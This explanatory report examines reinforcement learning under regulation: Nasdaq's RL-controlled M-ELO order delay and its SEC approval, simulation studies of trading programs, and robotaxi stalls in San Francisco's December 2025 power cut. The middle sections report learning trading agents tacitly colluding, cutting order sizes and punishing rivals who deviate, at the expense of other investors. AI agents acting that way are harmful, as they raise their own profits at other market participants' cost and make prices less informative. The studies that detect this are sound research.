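The best-documented case of reinforcement learning in a regulated market is a model that the Nasdaq exchange built for one of its order types. *Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes* (Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which sets how long an order must wait before it can trade but does not buy or sell anything itself.

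The order type is the Midpoint Extended Life Order (M-ELO), which trades halfway between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers ask. Both sides must wait before they can trade, which protects patient investors from faster traders. Suppose the midpoint is $100.00 and about to fall to $99.95. Without a wait, a fast trader who sees the fall coming could sell to a slower investor at $100.00. But a long wait also makes investors miss trades they want. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020.

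The model is trained to improve two measures, the fill rate and the mark-out. The fill rate is the fraction of incoming shares that trade. The mark-out is how far the midpoint moves in a set time after a trade, here one second, and a smaller move is better. Every 30 seconds, the model receives 142 measurements for each stock, such as the gap between the best buy and sell prices and the number of firms placing sell orders. It then leaves the wait unchanged, or raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. The model is a double deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each of these five actions, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

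Nasdaq trained the model in a simulator built from orders from the first quarter of 2022. The training data covered 380 of the 6,257 stocks traded with M-ELO, and those 380 stocks made up 67% of M-ELO volume. Changing the waiting time changes which orders users cancel before they execute, so the simulator also generated cancellations based on each user's past behaviour.

Nasdaq checked the simulator by running it with the old 10-millisecond wait and comparing the resulting trades with the real ones. Kafkes and colleagues report "high RMSE values", averaging above 0.95, as evidence of a close match. RMSE measures error, so high values would normally mean a poor match. These figures are probably mislabeled correlations. More importantly, the check used a 10-millisecond wait, while the model normally chooses waits of 2.5 milliseconds or less. A shorter wait might attract faster traders, but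 the simulator could not test this because it replayed past orders and changed only the cancellations.

The paper defines mark-outs as positive numbers that should be small, but the reward formula as printed gives a higher reward for larger ones. The formula for measuring improvement has the same reversed sign. This is probably a notation mistake, since Nasdaq describes the result as a reduction, but the paper alone is not enough to confirm it.

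### What the simulated test showed

Nasdaq used a walk-forward test. After the initial training, it retrained the last layers of the network on recent data and tested each version on later days. Compared with the 10-millisecond wait, the model had these results across stocks:

| Measure | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in fill rate | 6.8% | 11.8% | 18.0% | 20.3% |
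| Reduction in mark-out | −1.1% | 3.8% | 19.6% | 11.4% |

The averages give more weight to heavily traded stocks. In at least a quarter of the stocks, prices moved more after trades than they had with the old wait, so the change slightly weakened protection in those stocks.

Nasdaq adds the two averages to get a "combined" improvement of 31.7%. But a fixed wait of 0.25 milliseconds, with no learning, scored higher on this measure because more orders trade when the wait is so short. The model reduced mark-outs much more than the fixed wait did. The argument for using reinforcement learning therefore depends on this difference, which the combined figure doesn't show.

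### Fixed bounds around the model

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023) approved the order type on September 7, 2023, with these limits:

| Situation | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| Start of the trading day | 1.25 ms |
| Normal trading | 0.25 to 2.5 ms, with a change of at most 0.5 ms every 30 seconds |
| Extraordinary instability | 12 ms for at least 750 ms |
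| After a trading halt, or if the model's signal is missing | 12 ms until the next scheduled change |

A fixed rule, separate from the model, detects instability. Each time the best prices change, the rule measures the midpoint's range over the past three seconds. If the range exceeds a threshold, the wait immediately rises to 12 milliseconds. Nasdaq sets the threshold for each stock so that the rule would have applied for about 1% of the previous trading day, or roughly four minutes.

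This makes the threshold depend on how much the stock's price moved the day before. A 15-cent swing would trigger the protection after a calm day, when the threshold might be 3 cents, but not after a turbulent day, when it might be 20 cents. The protection could therefore be weaker on the second day of a crisis than on the first.

A program can easily verify that the model keeps its limits by checking that the wait is within the permitted range, but validating the range itself is harder. Nasdaq chose it through experiments, looking for the shortest wait that kept mark-outs similar to the old ones in stable periods, but live trading could show that 0.25 milliseconds is too short.

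### Objections and the SEC's answers

R. T. Leuchtkafer, who sent the SEC four letters about the proposal, objected that Nasdaq had described the system too vaguely and that its list of inputs was confusing. Nasdaq published all 142 inputs and later expanded the explanations. The SEC accepted this disclosure and considered the fixed limits and stated goals informative enough, although it conceded that the model's complete details are "not readily intelligible" for most purposes and that nobody could easily predict a particular waiting time.

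Leuchtkafer also argued that the exchange would be using discretion, as a broker does, because the same order in the same market could be held for a different time after the model is retrained. The SEC disagreed because the model follows a set procedure that does not change during the trading day. This answers the legal question, but traders still can't predict what next week's version will do.

A third dispute was about fairness between firms. Nasdaq had found no bias among the firms responsible for more than 95% of M-ELO activity, and Leuchtkafer asked about the rest. Nasdaq then tested the smaller firms and found that each would have had the same or a better fill rate. In its account of this extra test, the SEC does not mention the smaller firms' mark-outs, which measure how well the wait protects them.

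Nasdaq may retrain the model every week without new approval, but it must apply to the SEC before changing the inputs, the permitted range or the instability rule. It may release a retrained version only if that version improves on the current one, and it must keep a copy of every version. It also promised to alert traders if it expects an update to change fill rates or mark-outs by 10% or more. ESMA's warning about small changes applies here too, because four updates that each raised mark-outs by 8% would raise them by 36% in total without triggering an alert.

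The potential harm is limited, partly because M-ELO trades made up only about 0.12% of the value traded in the American stock market in July 2023. Using M-ELO is also voluntary, so investors who dislike the waiting times can choose another order type.

Basar (2024) reports in *Nasdaq to Offer its First AI-Powered Order Type in Q1* that Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, planned to launch the order type in the first quarter of 2024. That plan does not show whether Nasdaq still offers it in the approved form. The gains described above all come from simulation, so the monthly statistics that Nasdaq promised the SEC would be a better basis for judging the order type.

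### How far academic tests go

Academic papers on trading policies often end their testing with the held-out period. Wu and colleagues tested their Bitcoin policy on 918 days of later prices, and it returned 23.61%, or about 8.8% a year. With a volatility of 9.57%, the Sharpe ratio is about 0.9 before subtracting interest on cash. Among ten policies with no skill, the best would have an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 over the same period. The result may reflect real skill, but the test is too short to rule out luck if the researchers tried even a few alternatives.

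Duong and Huynh's test period, 2020 to 2022, includes a real stress test, the crash of March 2020. But one crash is only one observation, and the policy had no loss limit to test.

Orra and colleagues tested an explicit drawdown filter, but the drawdown in Taiwan looked too large for the limit to have worked. A trading firm that got this result should delay the release until it knows whether the limit was different, the filter failed or prices moved further than the filter was designed to handle. The researchers could have tested the filter on thousands of simulated price histories, including overnight crashes, and reported how often the policy exceeded its limit.

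## What can go wrong when every constraint on a single system holds?

Nearly every limit and test in driving and trading applies to a single car or trading program. But many systems can cause harm in combination, even if none of them breaks a rule. Trading programs may learn to stop competing with each other, or may all sell the same shares at once. Robotaxis that each stop for a good reason can together block a city's streets.

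### Two traders who hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market to find out whether trading programs can learn to collude without contact. In each period, traders buy and sell an asset that pays out its value when the period ends. Two speculators know this value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell at random, and a third group ignores news about the value and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent which, and raises the price when they are buying.

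Suppose the asset is usually worth $100 but will pay $112 today, and every share the speculators buy raises the price by one cent. Ignoring the noise traders, the possible results are:

| What the speculators do | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 each | $108.00 | $1,600 each |
| Both hold back | 300 each | $106.00 | $1,800 each |
| One holds back, the other takes advantage | 300 and 450 | $107.50 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

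The two speculators do best together when both keep their orders small, but each can gain $225 by placing a larger order. If both then compete for the next two periods, the one who placed the larger order loses $400 compared with keeping it small, so the threat of competition can keep both orders small.

No limit on a single trader would catch this collusion. The colluding traders place smaller orders than competing traders do, so they can stay within position limits and order caps more easily. Rules against manipulation don't fit well either, because these orders don't mislead anyone.

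### How the programs learned it

Dou and colleagues gave each speculator a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated long-run profit for every order size in every state. Here the state consists of the last price, the last value and the present value, and the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next state)

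The learning rate α was 0.01 and the discount factor ρ was 0.95. The programs chose order sizes at random early on, and later almost always chose the size with the highest estimate. Neither could see the other's orders.

To measure collusion, the researchers calculated how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards that of a perfect cartel, in which the speculators act as one:

index = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

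With little noise trading, the index averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the example above, an index of 0.75 means a profit of $1,750 each.

The programs had learned to punish aggressive trading. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for one period, both traded aggressively in the next period and lost profit, then returned to small orders. When the researchers removed the last price from the state, so that the programs could no longer react to it, the index fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the punishment kept profits high in that market.

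With a lot of noise trading, profits were also well above the competitive level, but forcing one program to deviate produced no response from the other. The high profits came from a learning bias. Suppose a large order earns 100 on average and a small one earns 90, and the program has estimated both correctly. One day the noise traders happen to buy too, the price jumps, and the large order loses 2,000. Ignoring future profits, the program's estimate for the large order falls to 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 2,000, or 79. The program switches to small orders and rarely tries the large one again, so it rarely corrects the estimate. After an unusually high profit, by contrast, the program repeats the order and its estimate falls back toward the average. Profits from large orders vary more, so the bias affects them most, and both programs end up trading too little.

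Other investors pay for the extra profit in both cases, and prices become less informative about the asset's value. The remedies differ. A lower learning rate weakens the bias, while a longer memory of past prices strengthened the collusion that relied on punishment.

### Is it collusion if nobody agreed?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves say that the programs had no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues in effect answer this by defining collusion by behaviour. They call a result collusive if the traders earn more than they would in competition and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. The investors on the other side lose the same amount with or without an agreement.

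A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that high profits count as collusion only if traders punish those who deviate from the cartel. To test this, they copy a running market, force one program to deviate in the copy, and compare its rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. In their trading market, Q-learning programs cut their order sizes 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, and their profits rose 46% of the way. But deviating was profitable, and the rival never reacted to it.

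That result fits Dou and colleagues' theory, which predicts that only the learning bias can keep profits high in a market without many investors who ignore news about the value. Tran and Yu's market has no such investors. "Collusion" is therefore a better word for programs that punish than for those that merely learned badly. But competition law targets agreements between people, so it may not cover either kind.

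### Do simple programs resemble real trading systems?

A Q-learning table is much simpler than a modern trading system and learns slowly. The simulated markets needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, 50 billion periods would take nearly 1,600 years. Yang (2025), discussing the paper in the workshop slides *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asks whether anyone trains for that long and points out that market conditions would change in the meantime.

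In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) used PPO to train ten pairs of neural-network trading programs. Each program had to sell 100 units within ten periods, and every sale lowered the price for both. All ten pairs learned to sell slowly at first, which cost both programs less than competing would have. When the researchers forced one program to make a larger first sale, the other sold faster over the next four periods, pushing the price down while the first still had units to sell. In every pair, the first program lost more from this response than it had gained from the larger sale.

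Training took 400,000 periods per pair, a fiftieth of the shortest Q-learning run. More capable programs can therefore learn to punish, and much faster. But the simulated price had almost no random movement, and each program trained against a single opponent. Firms can train programs for a long time in a simulator like the one RBC built for Aiden, but a policy that learns to cooperate with simulated rivals may not cooperate with another bank's program.

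Collusion isn't inevitable in simulations either. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), an adaptive agent competing with other profit-seeking agents captured a dominant share of the market. Evidence from real trading is scarce. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, found few studies of agents trading together in a live market and noted that one firm's records are not enough to show whether agents collude.

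### When similar programs sell together

Programs can also harm a market by reacting to bad news in the same way. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a market can work well even if individual traders are naive, as long as their mistakes are independent. Programs that share training data or an underlying model may make the same mistake at the same time.

Safety filters can have this effect too. For the portfolio worth 92 that must not fall below 90, a filter that assumes a worst return of −3% allows about 67 in shares. If the shares fall by 1%, the portfolio drops to 91.3 and the filter allows only 44, so the program has to sell about a third of its shares. If this sale makes up 1% of the day's trading volume and daily volatility is 2%, it moves the price by about 0.2% under the square-root law.

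If fifty firms use the same filter and hold similar portfolios, together they have to sell half a day's trading volume at once. The same law gives a price fall of about 1.4%, which is larger than the fall that started the selling. Each filter then requires its program to sell nearly half of the shares it has left. Every filter enforces its limit correctly, and a backtest of any one of them on past prices would not reveal the problem, because those prices come from a market in which the other forty-nine filters were not operating.

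A firm could assume a worse return to allow for other firms, but it doesn't know how many of them use a similar filter. A central bank or market regulator could find out by giving every firm the same scenario, such as a 5% fall in all shares, and asking how much its programs would sell. The firms would not have to reveal their code. If fifty firms each answered 1% of daily volume, each answer would look harmless, but the total would be an alarming 50% of daily volume.

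### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding, and it waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing to the California regulator that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and that answers took longer. Some cars stayed at the intersections, adding to the congestion. The company suspended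 its service at about 5:55 p.m.

During the outage, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that appeared to need outside help. Not all of these stops were at dark traffic lights, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars when it reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It also counts at least 63 cars that someone had to move by hand, while KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* gives Waymo's figure of 62.

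*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. Stopped cars also blocked public transport in at least seven incidents.

### Did the cars' safety rules cause the stops?

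A safety rule can cause long delays across a fleet even when every car follows it. Requiring an uncertain car to wait for confirmation makes sense for one car, but it assumes that a remote worker is free. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 45, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes about seven and a half minutes.

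The order in which remote workers answer the cars' requests also matters. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car that a remote worker has cleared still can't move if it is stuck behind another waiting robotaxi. Smith suggests that such jams are hard to resolve when a company treats each car as independent.

The queue does not explain every blockage, because firefighters found a Waymo blocking traffic near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests. A single car also blocked the ambulance, though the surge made it harder to reach someone who could move the car.

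Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and neither the company nor the city attributes the stops to reinforcement learning. A learned policy could cause the same problem, because driving filters often use a safe stop as their fallback. Tests of a filter with one car in simulated traffic can't show what happens when hundreds of cars use that fallback at once.

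Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for help. This shortens the queue but removes a human check from some crossings, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars cross dark junctions safely without it.

### What would a limit on a group look like?

A city could require that no more than ten robotaxis in a district block a lane for over two minutes at the same time:

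G( blocked_cars ≤ 10 )

A car can't check this rule with its own sensors, because the rule depends on what the other cars are doing. The rule also can't work as a filter on each car's next action, because if ten cars were already stuck, the filter would make the eleventh enter a junction even when it wasn't sure that this was safe. The company has to act earlier, by keeping cars out of the area or adding remote staff when the queue starts to grow.

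A limit on the average number of stops per day would be too weak. Spread over three months, 1,593 stops are about 18 a day, which few people in a large city would notice. A useful limit has to restrict how many stops happen together, and the cars have to stay within it in foreseeable emergencies, including an earthquake that cuts off their communications.

Waymo can count its own blocked cars, but if several companies operate in a city, only a public authority can add up the totals. California already requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more that need outside help, but it sets no maximum. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its total for the power cut, but San Francisco has no access to the detailed reports, which would show where the stops happened and how long they lasted. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to give its ratio of remote workers to cars. The city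 has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

In trading, a regulator could try to limit the collusion index, but it would have to know what competitive profits would be, which can be calculated in a simulation but not observed in a real market. High prices are also weak evidence of collusion because they may have an innocent cause. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that traders built on language models don't reliably reach competitive prices.

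Tran and Yu's forced deviation, which imposes a price cut to see how the other program responds, is a better test because programs with the same profits can behave very differently. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices, some against a rival that copied their last price and others against a rival that undercut them. When each model played against a copy of itself, both types could earn nearly cartel-level profits. The models trained against the copying rival did not respond to a price cut, while some of the others matched it in full. To run this test on real trading systems, a regulator would need working copies of competing firms' programs, which the firms would be reluctant to hand over.

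The trading rules now in force don't go that far. RTS 6 makes each firm test its own algorithms, so two programs can pass separately and still learn to trade less aggressively against each other. Oninvest's *Collusion of robots* reports that in 2025 the SEC withdrew the AI rules it had proposed in 2023, and that FINRA and the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, are discussing new reporting and control rules with market participants.
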